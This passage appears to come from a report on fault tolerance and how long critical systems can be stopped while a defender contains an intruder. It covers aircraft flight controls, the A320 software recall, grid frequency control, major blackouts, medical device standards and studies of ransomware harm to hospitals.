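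Bartley describes the lanes as identical, while FlightGlobal reports different sets of microprocessors in each computer. Both accounts agree that the lanes do identical calculations, which may be what Bartley meant. A later patent application, *Method and apparatus for obtaining high integrity and availability in multi-channel systems* (Yeh, 2005), describes a comparable architecture with at least three computer channels. Each channel has two lanes with dissimilar processors and compilers, so that a design error in one lane shows up as a disagreement between the two.

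Redundant computers cannot keep a system working if its only power supply or actuator fails. The 777's flight controls have three power systems, which normally draw on dedicated generators at the engines and can fall back on batteries or a small turbine in the airstream. Two actuators move each elevator and aileron, and three move the rudder. A failed actuator must also not block the healthy ones, so on the ailerons and the rudder it can switch to a mode in which it moves freely. If both actuators on an elevator fail, they lock it in place to prevent flutter, a destructive vibration.

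As faults accumulate, the system loses performance before it loses the ability to control the aeroplane. In secondary mode the aeroplane remains quite flyable, but it loses functions such as the one that makes the control wheel harder to turn when a pilot banks too steeply. In direct mode the electronic units that drive the actuators no longer use commands from the three computers. Two spoiler panels on the wings and a backup for the horizontal stabiliser have mechanical controls, which a software fault cannot disable.

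Airlines may use some of this margin to postpone repairs. Bartley reports that a 777 may carry passengers for ten days with two of its nine lanes out of action, if they are in different computers, and for one day with a whole computer out. This lets the airline avoid cancelling flights, but the aircraft flies with less protection against another fault.

### Landing without seeing the runway

In automatic landing, whether a system stops or carries on after a fault directly affects operations. On an instrument approach, the crew descends to a decision height, where they must climb away unless they can see the runway or its lights. The lowest decision height is 200 feet in Category I and 100 feet in Category II. It is lower in Category III, and some Category III operations have no decision height.

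How low a crew may go in Category III depends on what the autopilot does when it fails. A fail-passive autopilot, which a comparing pair can provide, disconnects and leaves the aeroplane steady, without a sudden change of course. The pilot then has to land by hand or climb away. Landing by hand requires seeing the runway, so the crew still needs a decision height. From 50 feet, for example, an aeroplane descending at a constant 12 feet a second would reach the ground in about four seconds, which leaves little time for a pilot to take over.

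A fail-operational autopilot has enough channels left after a fault to finish the landing by itself, so the crew can use an alert height instead of a decision height. If a channel fails above the alert height, the crew abandons the approach or continues under the rules for a less capable system. If one fails below it, the autopilot continues the landing, because the remaining channels need to work only until the aeroplane has touched down and slowed.

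The FAA usually has manufacturers assume that the aeroplane will meet the Category III weather it was designed for, so they cannot use the rarity of thick fog to lower the calculated risk. If a failure matters only during landing, the limit applies to each flight, and manufacturers may not average the risk over ten hours of cruise.

### The A320 recall

On 30 October 2025 an Airbus A320 on JetBlue flight 1230 from Cancún to Newark pitched down in cruise without pilot input. According to AirlineGeeks' *A320's Sudden Descent Linked to Faulty Computer* (2025), the autopilot stayed engaged and the crew diverted to Tampa and landed safely. Technicians later found that one of the aircraft's elevator aileron computers, or ELACs, had malfunctioned. *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue on 30/10/2025*, a notice from the French accident investigators, the BEA, reports that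 the dive lasted four to five seconds. The aeroplane lost only about 100 feet, but 18 passengers and 4 cabin crew suffered minor injuries, according to the American investigators' preliminary findings cited in AeroInside's *Jetblue A320 near Tampa on Oct 30th 2025*.

Four weeks later, on 28 November, Airbus (2025) announced that intense solar radiation might corrupt data the flight controls need, and asked airlines to act immediately. EASA issued an emergency order the same day. It attributes the weakness to a software update, and feared that in the worst case the elevator might move hard enough to overload the aircraft's structure. EASA's *Airworthiness Directive 2026-0134* (2026) has since replaced that order but keeps its central requirement that airlines replace or modify every affected ELAC, going from version L104 to L103+, before the aircraft's next flight after 29 November. Airlines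 could make up to three flights without passengers to get an aircraft to where mechanics could do the work.

Airbus did not say how many aircraft were affected. The National's *Airbus issues major A320 recall after flight-control incident* (2025) cites industry sources who put the number at about 6,000, more than half of the global fleet, and Kammel and Philip (2025), writing for Bloomberg, give the same figure. The share was smaller in the United States. The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; Airbus SAS Airplanes* (2026) applies to 2,007 aircraft on the American register, and the agency expected about 550 of them to need the change. It allowed three hours' work for each.

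The cause is less certain than the headlines about solar radiation suggested. *Single Event Upset*, from the Belgian solar physics centre SIDC, says a high-energy particle most likely flipped a bit in the computer's memory. BEA's notice places the event during a probable switchover from one ELAC to another, and EASA's directive calls the malfunction only a possible contributing factor. Three passengers have sued JetBlue, Airbus and Thales, which made the computer. Their lawyers point out that the French investigators did not name radiation as a likely cause, according to AirlineGeeks' *Passengers Sue JetBlue, Airbus Over Sudden Midair Descent*. The explanations are compatible, since a flipped bit might lead to a switchover, but public evidence does not yet settle the cause.

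Whatever triggered the dive, the aircraft's spare computers did not prevent it, and thousands of other aircraft carried the same software. A particle strikes one aircraft at a time, so the whole fleet was unlikely to fail at once. But every flight ran the same small risk, and the remedy meant taking a flight-control computer out of use for some hours. Regulators could order this at a day's notice because every aircraft in the air would soon be on the ground, where it needs no flight controls. The order required the remedy before an aircraft's next flight, so crews already airborne could finish their flights with the suspect software.

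### Where redundancy runs out

Extra channels add expense, weight and maintenance. If three channels each fail in 1 per cent of missions, mechanics will find something broken after almost 3 per cent of missions. The expense matters most to car makers, because they would pay for the spare hardware in every vehicle. Weiss, Younessi and Steinhorst (2023), in *Reliability Analysis of Gracefully Degrading Automotive Systems*, simulated a cheaper scheme for automated cars. When a computer fails, the car restarts its critical programs on other computers and shuts down less important programs to make room. In a scenario with a balanced mix of programs, this cut the extra resources needed for redundancy by 80 per cent compared with backups that run all the time. However, the less important programs became less reliable, and the scheme suits only functions that can tolerate the gap while a backup starts.

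Comparing, voting and switching require extra parts and software, which can also fail. If BEA is right about the switchover, the JetBlue dive happened during the step that should have kept the controls working. The FAA acknowledges that exhaustive testing may be impossible for highly integrated systems, because nobody can list all the states they can be in. It relies instead on a disciplined development process, which reduces errors but cannot prove that none are left.

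Voting detects disagreement, so it cannot catch an error that every channel shares. If all nine lanes of a 777's flight computers received the same wrong altitude, they would all compute the same wrong command. Voting among three separate sensors can also fail. If two altimeters stick at 500 feet while the third correctly shows 200, the middle value is 500, and the computers reject the only altimeter that works. A sensor that measures the same quantity by a different physical principle protects against this better than a fourth copy would.

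Safety analyses also leave some faults out. The FAA cautions that the usual part-by-part analysis covers only the main ways in which each part fails, so it may miss an obscure fault, such as an intermittent short circuit that also disables the monitor meant to detect it. The agency also considers it infeasible to quantify crew errors. Its definition of external events, which covers lightning and bird strikes, expressly excludes sabotage. The one-in-a-billion figure therefore does not include an intruder who reaches every channel and so becomes a common cause of failure. Even replicated controllers that can tolerate malicious members can tolerate only a limited number of them.

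## Grid frequency control: what can stop and for how long

A large power grid has more redundancy than any airliner, with hundreds of generators that can stand in for one another. But electromagnetic forces keep all the conventional generators on an alternating-current grid in step, so they speed up and slow down together. NERC's *Balancing and Frequency Control* (2021), a guide from the body that sets reliability standards for North American grids, describes each of the continent's four main grids as a single large machine. That machine has to keep turning at almost exactly the right speed, but much of the computing around it can stop for a while, and a defender needs to know which parts can.

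### What frequency measures

Alternating current repeatedly reverses direction, completing 50 cycles a second in Europe and 60 in North America, or 50 and 60 hertz (Hz). The generators' speed sets this frequency. When customers draw more power than the turbines put in, the difference comes from the generators' rotational energy, so they slow down and the frequency falls. When the turbines put in too much, the frequency rises. Frequency therefore shows at any moment whether the grid as a whole has too little power or too much.

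NERC compares the grid to a water tank that pumps fill and customers drain, with frequency as the water level. The grid stores very little energy. *Inertia and the Power Grid* (Denholm, Mai and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a grid with 30,000 megawatts (MW) of demand and thirty generators of 1,000 MW each. If one generator fails, the energy in the other 29 rotors could in theory supply the whole demand for just under four seconds. Very little of that energy is usable, because in most of the United States automatic equipment starts to disconnect customers at 59.5 Hz, less than 1 per cent below normal. The energy released before frequency falls that far would supply the whole demand for less than a tenth of a second, but it lasts about two seconds in the example because it only has to replace one generator out of thirty.

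### Eight seconds

The rate at which frequency changes follows from the swing equation:

df/dt = f0·ΔP/(2H)

Here f0 is the normal frequency. ΔP is supply minus demand, as a share of the capacity of the running generators, so it is negative in a shortage. H is the inertia constant, the number of seconds a generator could deliver its rated power from its rotation alone. Denholm and colleagues give a typical range of 2 to 7 seconds, with hydroelectric plants at the low end. The factor of 2 in the equation appears because a rotor's energy depends on the square of its speed, so a rotor that slows by 1 per cent loses about 2 per cent of its energy.

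If a 50 Hz grid with H = 4 seconds loses 5 per cent of its supply and nothing responds, its frequency changes by 50 × (−0.05)/8, or −0.31 Hz per second. After about 8 seconds it reaches 47.5 Hz, where power stations in Europe may disconnect to protect their machinery. Each station that disconnects makes the shortage worse for the rest.

Many electric motors slow down with the grid and draw less power, which usually reduces the shortage a little as the frequency falls. If demand drops by 1 per cent of capacity for each hertz, the frequency after t seconds is 5 × (1 − e^(−t/16)) Hz below normal, and it passes 47.5 Hz after about 11 seconds. It would eventually level off at 45 Hz, where demand would have fallen by the missing 5 per cent, but the power stations would have disconnected long before then.

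These figures describe a grid without any defences. In continental Europe, equipment starts to disconnect customers automatically at 49.0 Hz, according to *Investigation on Default Frequency Support Settings of New Flexibilities in CE* (2024) by ENTSO-E, the association of European transmission operators. The grid in the example would reach that frequency in just over three seconds, which is too little time for any control room to diagnose a fault and telephone a power station.

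### From the rotor to the control room

Inertia slows a fall in frequency without needing a computer, but it cannot stop the fall. Denholm and colleagues point out that operators cannot change a generator's inertia while the machine is running in step with the grid.

A governor measures its generator's speed and opens a valve to let in more steam or water when the speed drops. Early governors used spinning metal balls to move a lever, and most modern ones use electronic sensors. They respond within seconds, without outside instructions. NERC gives a typical droop setting of 5 per cent, which means that a 5 per cent frequency error would make the governor change output by the generator's full capacity. If every remaining generator in the example had such a governor and enough spare capacity, losing 5 per cent of supply would leave the frequency only about 0.13 Hz below normal. In practice,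 many generators have no spare capacity and valves take time to move, so the frequency dips further before it settles.

Governors stop the frequency from falling but do not bring it back to normal. The control room restores it with a program called automatic generation control. The program typically collects readings from the grid every two to six seconds, calculates the imbalance and signals selected power stations to raise or lower their output. It runs on the energy management system (EMS), the computers operators use to monitor and control the grid. Over longer periods, dispatchers and electricity markets determine which plants run and which stay in reserve.

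| Layer | Where it acts | Time frame given by NERC | If it stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inertia | each rotor | 0–12 seconds | cannot stop while the rotor turns in step with the grid |
| Governors | each generator | 10–60 seconds | frequency keeps falling until demand drops to match supply |
| Automatic generation control | control room | 1–10 minutes | frequency drifts and the governors use up their spare capacity |
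| Dispatch and reserves | control rooms and markets | 10 minutes to hours | plants follow outdated schedules and nobody replaces used reserves |

An example with invented numbers suggests that a grid could run on its governors alone for tens of minutes after automatic generation control stops, whereas it would have only seconds if the governors stopped. Suppose automatic control stops on a weekday morning, when demand is rising by 1 per cent of capacity every ten minutes, and nobody adjusts the power stations by hand. With a droop of 5 per cent at every generator, each of these rises lowers the frequency of a 50 Hz grid by 0.025 Hz. According to ENTSO-E's *Frequency stability criteria*, Europe's fast reserves are there to keep the frequency between 49.8 and 50.2 Hz. The grid would leave that band after 80 minutes, or after 20 if only a quarter of the generating capacity responded. Operators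 can extend this time considerably by telephoning power stations, because output needs changing only every few minutes, which is slow enough for people to do by hand.

Any one governor can stop safely, as long as the others keep working. NERC warns that without governor action the loss of a generator could lead to cascading outages or a complete collapse. A grid with hundreds of governors is fail-operational for the loss of one, and it is protected against losing them all because they are separate devices in separate places. If many of them shared the same faulty software, that protection would be weaker than one would expect from their number, as it was for the A320's flight-control computers.

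Wind turbines, solar panels and batteries connect to the grid through inverters, electronic devices that do not inherently provide inertia. Denholm and colleagues do not consider this a serious obstacle to much more wind and solar power. Inverters can respond many times faster than valves, so the grid needs less inertia, and Texas had already met 58 per cent of its demand from wind at one point in 2019. But an inverter's response depends on software. As inverters replace heavy rotors, the grid relies on more computers that have to work within a fraction of a second, and a defender can safely switch off fewer computers.

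### When the control room goes blind

Control rooms fairly often lose functions of their energy management system (EMS), the computers operators use to monitor and control the grid. NERC's *Analysis and Risk Mitigations* refers to 521 EMS events that companies reported voluntarily between October 2013 and April 2019, or nearly eight a month. NERC's *EMS Special Assessment* (2021) counts 88 events in 2018 and 74 in 2019, and finds that the loss of EMS functions did not directly lead to the loss of any generation, transmission lines or customer load in those two years.

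A control centre in Travis County, Texas, completely lost its ability to monitor or control its part of the grid from 4:00 p.m. to 6:34 p.m. on 15 February 2021, during the worst electricity emergency in the state's history. The *OE-417 Electric Emergency and Disturbance Report* (2021), a list of incidents that companies must report to the US Department of Energy, includes this outage but gives the resulting loss as 0 MW and 0 customers.

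This is good evidence that a control room's computers can stop while the grid keeps working, as one would expect if the governors need no instructions. It doesn't show that stopping them is harmless in general. Even if 1 per cent of such events led to a loss of power, there would be about a one in five chance of seeing no losses in 162 events. The events were also accidents, and typically affected one company at a time while its neighbours and the regional coordinators could still see their own parts of the grid. The record therefore doesn't cover a defender shutting down dozens of control rooms on the same afternoon to contain an intruder.

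The industry also prepares for more severe failures. NERC has a standard for the loss of a control centre's functions, and its *RSTC Agenda June 11 2024* (2024) lists for approval a guideline on running generating units during a complete loss of communications.

### The alarms that failed silently

At 2:14 p.m. on 14 August 2003, the alarm software in the control room of FirstEnergy, an Ohio utility, stopped working without the operators noticing, according to the *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004) by a joint American and Canadian task force. The failure did no harm for about 50 minutes. Between 3:05 and 3:41 p.m., three of the company's high-voltage lines touched trees and switched off, and their current moved to the remaining lines. The operators saw no alarms and did not reduce the load. Shortly after 4 p.m., the overload turned into a cascade of failures that cut power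 to about 50 million people in the United States and Canada.

According to the task force's interim findings, as quoted by IT World Canada, key staff may not have known they needed to act because the alarm system was malfunctioning. The investigators found no evidence of sabotage. NERC's *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004) attributes the blackout to what the people and organisations involved did and failed to do, including failing to keep trees away from the lines, and rejects the idea that the alarm software caused it. The two accounts are compatible. A grid can run without alarms as long as nothing else goes wrong, so a monitoring system's grace time ends at the next serious fault, and nobody knows when that will be.

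Operators who know that their instruments have failed can telephone their neighbours, send staff to substations and run the grid with a wider margin. FirstEnergy's operators did not know their alarms had failed, and took the absence of alarms as a sign that all was well. Deliberately switching off a monitoring system is safer than a silent failure of the same computers, because the defender can tell everyone in the control room beforehand. An intruder who has tampered with the displays may leave operators as unaware of the problem as those at FirstEnergy were.

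### Texas, February 2021

Monitoring matters most when the grid is short of power. In February 2021 extreme cold disabled power stations across Texas. Many of the generators still running would have disconnected if the frequency had stayed below 59.4 Hz for nine minutes, according to *The February 2021 Cold Weather Outages* (2021), the joint inquiry by NERC and the federal energy regulator, FERC.

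Community Impact's *Texas power system was less than 5 minutes from collapse* (2021) describes the events based on an account by ERCOT, the company that runs the Texas grid. In the early hours of 15 February, ERCOT had already ordered utilities to cut 2,000 MW of demand when the frequency fell below 59.4 Hz. It then ordered them to cut another 3,000 MW. The frequency recovered for a few seconds, then dropped to 59.302 Hz. At 1:55 a.m., about 4 minutes and 37 seconds before the grid would have collapsed, ERCOT ordered a further cut of 3,500 MW. Two minutes later, the frequency was back at around 59.7 Hz. ERCOT ordered a final cut of 2,000 MW at 2:00 a.m.

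Denholm and colleagues give 59.3 Hz as the level at which automatic disconnection of customers starts in Texas. The frequency stopped falling 0.002 Hz above that level. Between 59.3 and 59.4 Hz, the nine-minute limit was running but the frequency was still too high to trigger automatic disconnection. During that time, the grid depended on operators who could see the frequency and get orders to the utilities. The control centre in Travis County lost its monitoring 14 hours later without consequences. If ERCOT's own control room had lost its monitoring at 1:55 a.m., the operators would have had less than five minutes to notice and find another way to give the order.

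If the generators had disconnected, the frequency would have dropped below 59.3 Hz and automatic equipment would have started to cut off customers. That might have prevented a total blackout, but nobody can be sure, because the grid was already losing plants faster than operators could replace them. According to FERC and NERC, an average of 34,000 MW of generation was out of service for more than two days, nearly half of the highest winter demand Texas had recorded that year.

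The rolling blackouts that saved the Texas grid also caused harm. ERCOT eventually ordered 20,000 MW of them, and more than 4.5 million people lost power, according to FERC's *Final Report February 2021 Freeze Underscores Winterization Recommendations* (2021). At least 210 people died during the freeze, according to the joint inquiry, and many of the deaths were connected to the power cuts. In the terms used for single systems, the grid was fail-degraded in the sense that most of it kept running at reduced output, but this state was not safe for people without heating in freezing weather.

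### Spain and Portugal, April 2025

A grid must continuously control voltage as well as frequency. Voltage, which behaves roughly like pressure in a water pipe, tends to rise on long, lightly loaded lines. Generators and devices called shunt reactors hold it down by absorbing reactive power, which flows back and forth in an alternating-current grid without doing useful work. If the voltage gets too high, generators disconnect to avoid damage.

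This is how mainland Spain and Portugal lost all their power on 28 April 2025. ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), the briefing on its investigation, calls it the most severe blackout in Europe in more than 20 years and the first caused by excessive voltage. The end came within half a minute:

| Local time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:32:57 | generators producing 355 MW near Granada disconnect |
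| 12:33:16 | another 727 MW disconnects in Badajoz |
| 12:33:17 | another 928 MW disconnects across five provinces |
| 12:33:19 | the peninsula starts to fall out of step with the rest of Europe |
| 12:33:21 | the last alternating-current lines to neighbouring countries disconnect |
| 12:33:24 | the system collapses completely |

The time of the final collapse comes from ENTSO-E's first reconstruction (2025). Digital Substation, a trade publication, puts the lost demand at 25,638 MW in Spain and 5,900 MW in Portugal. The three groups of generators in the table total only 2,010 MW, about 6 per cent of that demand. Each generator that disconnected had helped to hold the voltage down, so its loss raised the voltage for the others. Disconnecting put each generator in its own safe state, whether it did so as designed or with settings stricter than the rules intended, but made the grid as a whole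 less safe.

The automatic defences in both countries cut off customers, which is the right response to a shortage of power. ENTSO-E concludes that this could not stop a collapse caused by overvoltage. Cutting off demand can make overvoltage worse, because lines that carry less power tend to have a higher voltage.

Spain also had shunt reactors that might have helped. At 12:32 about 58 per cent of their capacity was connected, and operators had no time to switch in the rest by hand. Many renewable plants absorbed reactive power in a fixed proportion to their output, regardless of the voltage, while some conventional plants absorbed less than the rules required. The investigators found no single cause, and their findings do not suggest that a control-room computer failed. The control rooms were staffed and working, but the voltage rose faster than anyone could act. A defender who plans to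 replace an automatic controller with people should therefore first check how fast the process can go out of control.

The briefing acknowledges major repercussions for citizens and society but gives no number of deaths.

### Why a dead grid is not a safe state

A grid without power is failing at its function, which is to supply people. Patients on ventilators and the cooling pumps of reactors then depend on whatever batteries and generators they have, and before long so do phones and waterworks. These dangers remain even though a dead line gives nobody an electric shock and generators that disconnected in time are undamaged.

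Operators cannot simply switch the grid back on after a blackout, because most power stations need electricity for their own pumps, fans and controls before they can generate any, and they normally take it from the grid. A few, called black-start plants, can start without outside power. Many of these are hydroelectric, because letting water into a turbine takes little energy. Operators use a black-start plant to energise a line, connect some customers to give the generator a load, and then supply a larger power station so that it can start too. This creates a small electrical island, which they join to others once the frequencies match.

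The swing equation shows why restoring a grid after a blackout is slow. Suppose operators connect a town that needs 50 MW. On a 30,000 MW grid with an inertia constant (H) of 4 seconds, the frequency falls at about 0.01 Hz per second, which is negligible. On a 500 MW island of hydroelectric plants with H = 2 seconds, the town's demand equals a tenth of the capacity, and the frequency falls at 1.25 Hz per second. Unless the governors respond at once, the island collapses within a few seconds and the operators have to start again. NERC therefore requires black-start units to be able to control frequency on their own.

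Spain and Portugal had outside help in restoring power. According to ENTSO-E, a line from France was live again at 12:44, eleven minutes after the collapse, and the connection with Morocco followed at 13:04, while Spanish hydroelectric plants began their black starts. Restoration in Spain ended at 4:00 the next morning, according to Balkan Green Energy News' *Blackout in Spain, Portugal started with 2,200 MW power production loss*. Digital Substation puts the restoration time at 12 hours in Portugal and 16 in Spain. Restoring power after a collapse would have been harder in Texas in 2021, because its grid is separate and has only small direct-current links to its neighbours.

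Operators need the control room's computers far more during a restart than on a normal day, because they have to balance several fragile islands at once and know which lines are live. The Energy Bar Association (2023) lists a joint study from June 2017 by FERC, NERC and regional bodies on how to plan a restoration when these systems are unavailable. An intruder in the control room could make them unavailable. Defenders can shut the computers down while the grid is running and rely on the governors for a time, but if they wait until after a collapse, they may have to rebuild the grid with computers that nobody trusts.

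The restart time counts against the grace time, and the Iberian grid took 12 to 16 hours to restart even with two neighbouring grids still running. Deliberately shutting down the whole grid would therefore be unsafe for anyone who could not manage that long without grid power, even if the defenders found the intruder in the first minute.

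## Life support and hospitals: from the device to the ward

Hospitals keep batteries and generators because patients on ventilators cannot wait for the grid to recover, which took 12 hours in the Iberian blackout. A ventilator can also break down while the power is on, and the danger then depends as much on the patient as on the machine.

### Ventilators and pacemakers

A ventilator pushes air into the lungs through a mask or a tube in the windpipe. If it stopped with its valves closed, a patient on a sealed tube would suffocate, so manufacturers commonly add a valve that opens to room air when the machine fails. A patient who can breathe unaided is then in a safe state without the ventilator, so o(f) = 0. An open valve does not help a paralysed patient, who may suffer brain damage within minutes, so the same fault gives o(f) = −1. A patient's value can change during the day, because anaesthetists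 often use drugs that paralyse the breathing muscles for the length of an operation.

A pacemaker sends small electrical pulses to a heart that would otherwise beat too slowly. Many models coordinate two chambers of the heart and pace it faster when the patient climbs stairs. After a serious internal fault, such a pacemaker typically drops to a simple backup mode that stimulates one chamber at a preset rate. This response is fail-degraded because the heart keeps beating, though the patient may tire easily. Switching off would be a poor choice, since the patient may be alone and asleep when the fault occurs.

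A patient on a ventilator in hospital usually has staff within earshot and a self-inflating bag beside the bed. If the ventilator fails, a nurse can squeeze the bag to push air into the lungs. The bag needs no electricity or software, so it shares few causes of failure with the ventilator. A fault that would make the ventilator alone fail-unsafe leaves the ventilator, nurse and bag together fail-degraded, as long as the alarm sounds and somebody comes within the few minutes of grace time.

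The number of staff limits this fallback. At 12 breaths a minute, a nurse squeezes the bag 720 times an hour and can do little else. Suppose a night shift of 15 people looks after 20 ventilated patients. One broken ventilator occupies one member of staff. If all 20 stop together, five patients have nobody to squeeze the bag, and no one is free to fetch help. A defender can therefore safely take ventilators out of use one at a time, after connecting a spare, but cannot safely stop them all at once.

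### Safe after a single fault

The main international standard for medical electrical equipment is IEC 60601-1, which the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) published in its third edition as *Medical electrical equipment* (2005). It does not cover the implanted parts of devices such as pacemakers. For the equipment it covers, the standard requires manufacturers to make designs "single fault safe" or to show that the risk is acceptable anyway. Equipment is single fault safe if it remains free of unacceptable risk throughout its expected service life when one protective measure is defective or one abnormal condition is present.

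A manufacturer can meet this requirement with one protection that is very unlikely to fail, such as a support that can hold eight times its load. It can also add a second protection, but then either the second must be very unlikely to fail during the equipment's life, or somebody must detect the first fault before the second protection fails. If one fault causes another, IEC counts the two as one, much as the FAA does for aircraft. Faults that are very likely to occur, or that cannot be detected, count as normal conditions, and manufacturers have to consider them in combination with other faults.

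Regular tests greatly reduce the time a failed alarm goes unnoticed, as they do for hidden failures in aircraft. If a ventilator's alarm fails on average once in 100,000 hours (an invented figure) and nobody tests it during a service life of 50,000 hours, the alarm will be out of action for about a fifth of that time on average. Testing it every 24 hours reduces this to about one hour in 8,000.

A ventilator can be free of electric shocks and fires and still fail to deliver air. The IEC covers this under "essential performance". According to MEDTEQ's *IEC 60601-1 Clause 4.5 Alternate solutions*, a blog post by a specialist in testing such equipment, this means performance whose loss or degradation beyond set limits would create an unacceptable risk. Manufacturers decide which functions qualify and how much risk is acceptable. The Johner Institute, a consultancy, reports in *essential performance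 of medical devices* that an official interpretation extends the single-fault requirement to essential performance.

Because the definition depends on risk, it matters who is nearby. A manufacturer might reasonably let an intensive-care ventilator stop with a loud alarm, since a trained nurse can take over, but the same stop would be much harder to accept in a ventilator for a paralysed patient at home. MEDTEQ argues that a single risk-based rule is too simple to select which of a device's possibly thousands of specifications need checking after each test. The single-fault approach has a more serious limit for a defender, because an intruder can cause several faults at once.

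### When a spacecraft may go home

Astronauts cannot be transferred to a nearby hospital. In its technical standard, NASA (2023) requires crewed spacecraft to tolerate at least one failure without a catastrophic event, which essentially means the death or permanent disability of someone on board. Engineers use a safety analysis to determine whether a system must tolerate more failures and whether its backup must have a different design. NASA exempts parts such as the walls of pressure vessels, for which it relies on approved strength margins.

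After the first failure, the crew may end the mission early. NASA accepts this as failure tolerance if the crew comes home using the normal systems. An escape from an exploding rocket does not count, even if everyone survives, because the catastrophe has already happened. Fire extinguishers and pressure suits do not count either, because they only limit the effects of a hazard and may be overwhelmed.

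The rule lets astronauts give up the mission, but their air supply has to last until they land. The return takes hours from low orbit and about three days from the Moon.

NASA also requires that any function whose loss would be catastrophic can work without communication with Earth. A hospital that wants to disconnect its networks likewise needs bedside ventilators and pumps that keep running when they cannot reach another computer.

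### The machines run but the information stops

Containing a cyberattack can cut off the same services as the attack itself. On 13 October 2021, ransomware, malicious software that makes data or computers unusable until the victim pays, locked every computer at Hillel Yaffe, an Israeli hospital. Staff did not know which patients were on their own wards, according to *When all computers shut down*, an account of the attack. The hospital immediately blocked internet access to prevent further damage, which also cut off electronic records and laboratory and imaging results.

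Precautions also added to the disruption when the WannaCry ransomware reached England's National Health Service (NHS) in May 2017. *A retrospective impact analysis of the WannaCry cyberattack on the NHS* (Ghafur, Kristensen and colleagues, 2019) counts 34 infected hospital trusts, the organisations that run NHS hospitals. Another 46 trusts were not infected but reported disruption because they had taken preventive action or shared systems with infected organisations.

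Some of the affected systems are easy to overlook. *Unveiling Patient-Level Harms and At-Risk Clinical Groups During Hospital Cyberattacks*, a systematic review, describes a French hospital that cancelled operations because it could no longer verify that its instruments were sterile. Social media posts in the review mention networked fridges for blood products, door locks, paging and the pneumatic tubes that carry specimens. These posts cannot show how often such problems occur, but they suggest what a hospital should check before it disconnects anything.

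### Do patients die?

Health economists have found many cases in which hospitals treat patients more intensively without improving their health, so fewer tests and treatments may not lead to more deaths. McGlave, Neprash and Nikpay were therefore unsure, before their study *Hacked to Pieces*, how ransomware would affect patients. They linked 74 attacks on 163 American hospitals between 2016 and 2021 to claims data from Medicare, the public insurance scheme mainly for people aged 65 and over.

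In the first week of an attack, the number of patients fell by 17 to 25 per cent, depending on the department, and recovered within two to three weeks. To measure deaths, McGlave and colleagues focused on patients who were already in hospital when staff discovered the attack, because the attack had not influenced which hospital they chose or whether it admitted them.

Patients present on the day of an attack tend to be sicker than average, because sicker patients tend to stay longer and so are more likely to be there on any given day. The researchers corrected for this by making the same comparison at other hospitals. For example, if 33 of every 1,000 patients whose stays at the attacked hospitals ended in the previous five weeks died there, compared with 62 of every 1,000 present on the day of the attack, the difference would be 29 deaths per 1,000. If the figures at hospitals without an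 attack were 33 and 50, being present on a particular day would account for 17 of those deaths, and the attack for the other 12.

The actual estimates depend on the comparison group:

| Patients already in hospital | Comparison hospitals | Extra in-hospital deaths per 1,000 | Relative increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| All attacks | others in the same state, outside the local market | 7.7 | 20.7% |
| All attacks | hospitals that suffered an attack later | 12 | 36.0% |
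| 31 severe attacks | range across both groups | 12.8–18.7 | 35.9–55.3% |

The published version of *Hacked to Pieces* (Neprash, McGlave and Nikpay, 2026) gives a relative increase of 34 to 38 per cent, according to the abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The Effects of Ransomware Attacks on Hospitals and Patients* (2026).

This is fairly strong evidence that the attacks caused deaths. Attackers hit larger hospitals more often, but no hospital characteristic consistently predicted when they would strike, and death rates at the attacked hospitals were not already rising. The result also held when the researchers left out the two largest attacks. However, the lowest estimate in the table narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance (P = 0.07). The working paper's percentages are also relative to the death rate of patients who had left before the attack. Patients in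 hospital on the day of the attack were probably already at greater risk, so their own risk would have risen by a smaller percentage. In the example above, 12 extra deaths are 36 per cent of 33 but only 24 per cent of 50.

McGlave and colleagues found no similar rise in deaths within 30 days of discharge. Some patients who died in hospital might have died within weeks anyway, or the effect might be too small to detect among the larger number of deaths over a month. The study is therefore stronger evidence that attacks increase deaths in hospital than it is for any estimate of the years of life lost.

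WannaCry appears to have been less deadly. Dameff, Tully and colleagues (2023) report in *Ransomware Attack Associated With Disruptions at Adjacent Emergency Departments in the US* that Ghafur and colleagues found no difference in mortality between the week of the attack and the NHS baseline. A researcher stopped the spread in less than 24 hours, and the technical recovery was fairly quick. The two findings are compatible if longer and more severe disruptions cause more harm, but one short attack is not enough to establish that.

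### The hospital next door

When a hospital loses its computers, ambulances can go to neighbouring hospitals, which are therefore part of its fallback. Dameff and colleagues studied two emergency departments in San Diego after ransomware hit another organisation's four hospitals on 1 May 2021. They compared the four weeks before the attack with the four weeks of attack and recovery and the four weeks after that.

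During the attack, the two departments received 2,354 patients by ambulance, up from 1,741. The number who left without seeing a clinician more than doubled, from 158 to 360, and the median wait for a treatment room rose from 21 to 31 minutes. Confirmed strokes rose from 22 to 47, but the time to a brain scan did not increase significantly, so the departments still protected at least one very urgent service.

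The study had no comparison region, so an unrelated rise in illness could explain part of the change. Nearly two-thirds of the increase in total daily visits persisted after the attacked hospitals had recovered. Ambulance arrivals fell back much further, and diverting ambulances directly raises arrivals at other hospitals, so the attack convincingly explains most of the increase in ambulance arrivals. The study did not measure deaths, but McGlave and colleagues did and found no evidence of higher mortality at neighbouring hospitals.

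That reassuring result comes from attacks that left most hospitals in a region working. If hospitals with a share s of a region's capacity lose a fifth of their patients to the other hospitals, the number of patients at those other hospitals rises by a fraction 0.2 × s/(1 − s). The increase is 7 per cent when a quarter of the capacity is affected. When three-quarters is affected, it is 60 per cent, which few hospitals could absorb. A single software fault can hit many hospitals at once, as a defective update from the security firm CrowdStrike did in July 2024.

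### A laboratory outside the hospital

On 3 June 2024, ransomware struck Synnovis, a company that runs laboratories for hospitals and general practitioners in south-east London. The attack slowed the hospitals' blood tests. The Independent reports that more than 1,000 cancer treatments were delayed and more than 1,000 operations were postponed. According to the BBC's *Ransomware attack contributed to patient's death*, the attack disrupted more than 10,000 appointments.

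Other laboratories took over some of the work for about three months. NHS England's *Latest media statement on Synnovis cyber-attack* announced the end of this help for hospital pathology while patients were still waiting for blood tests. Patient Safety Learning describes a review of possible harm covering three hospital trusts, two mental health trusts and primary care in six boroughs.

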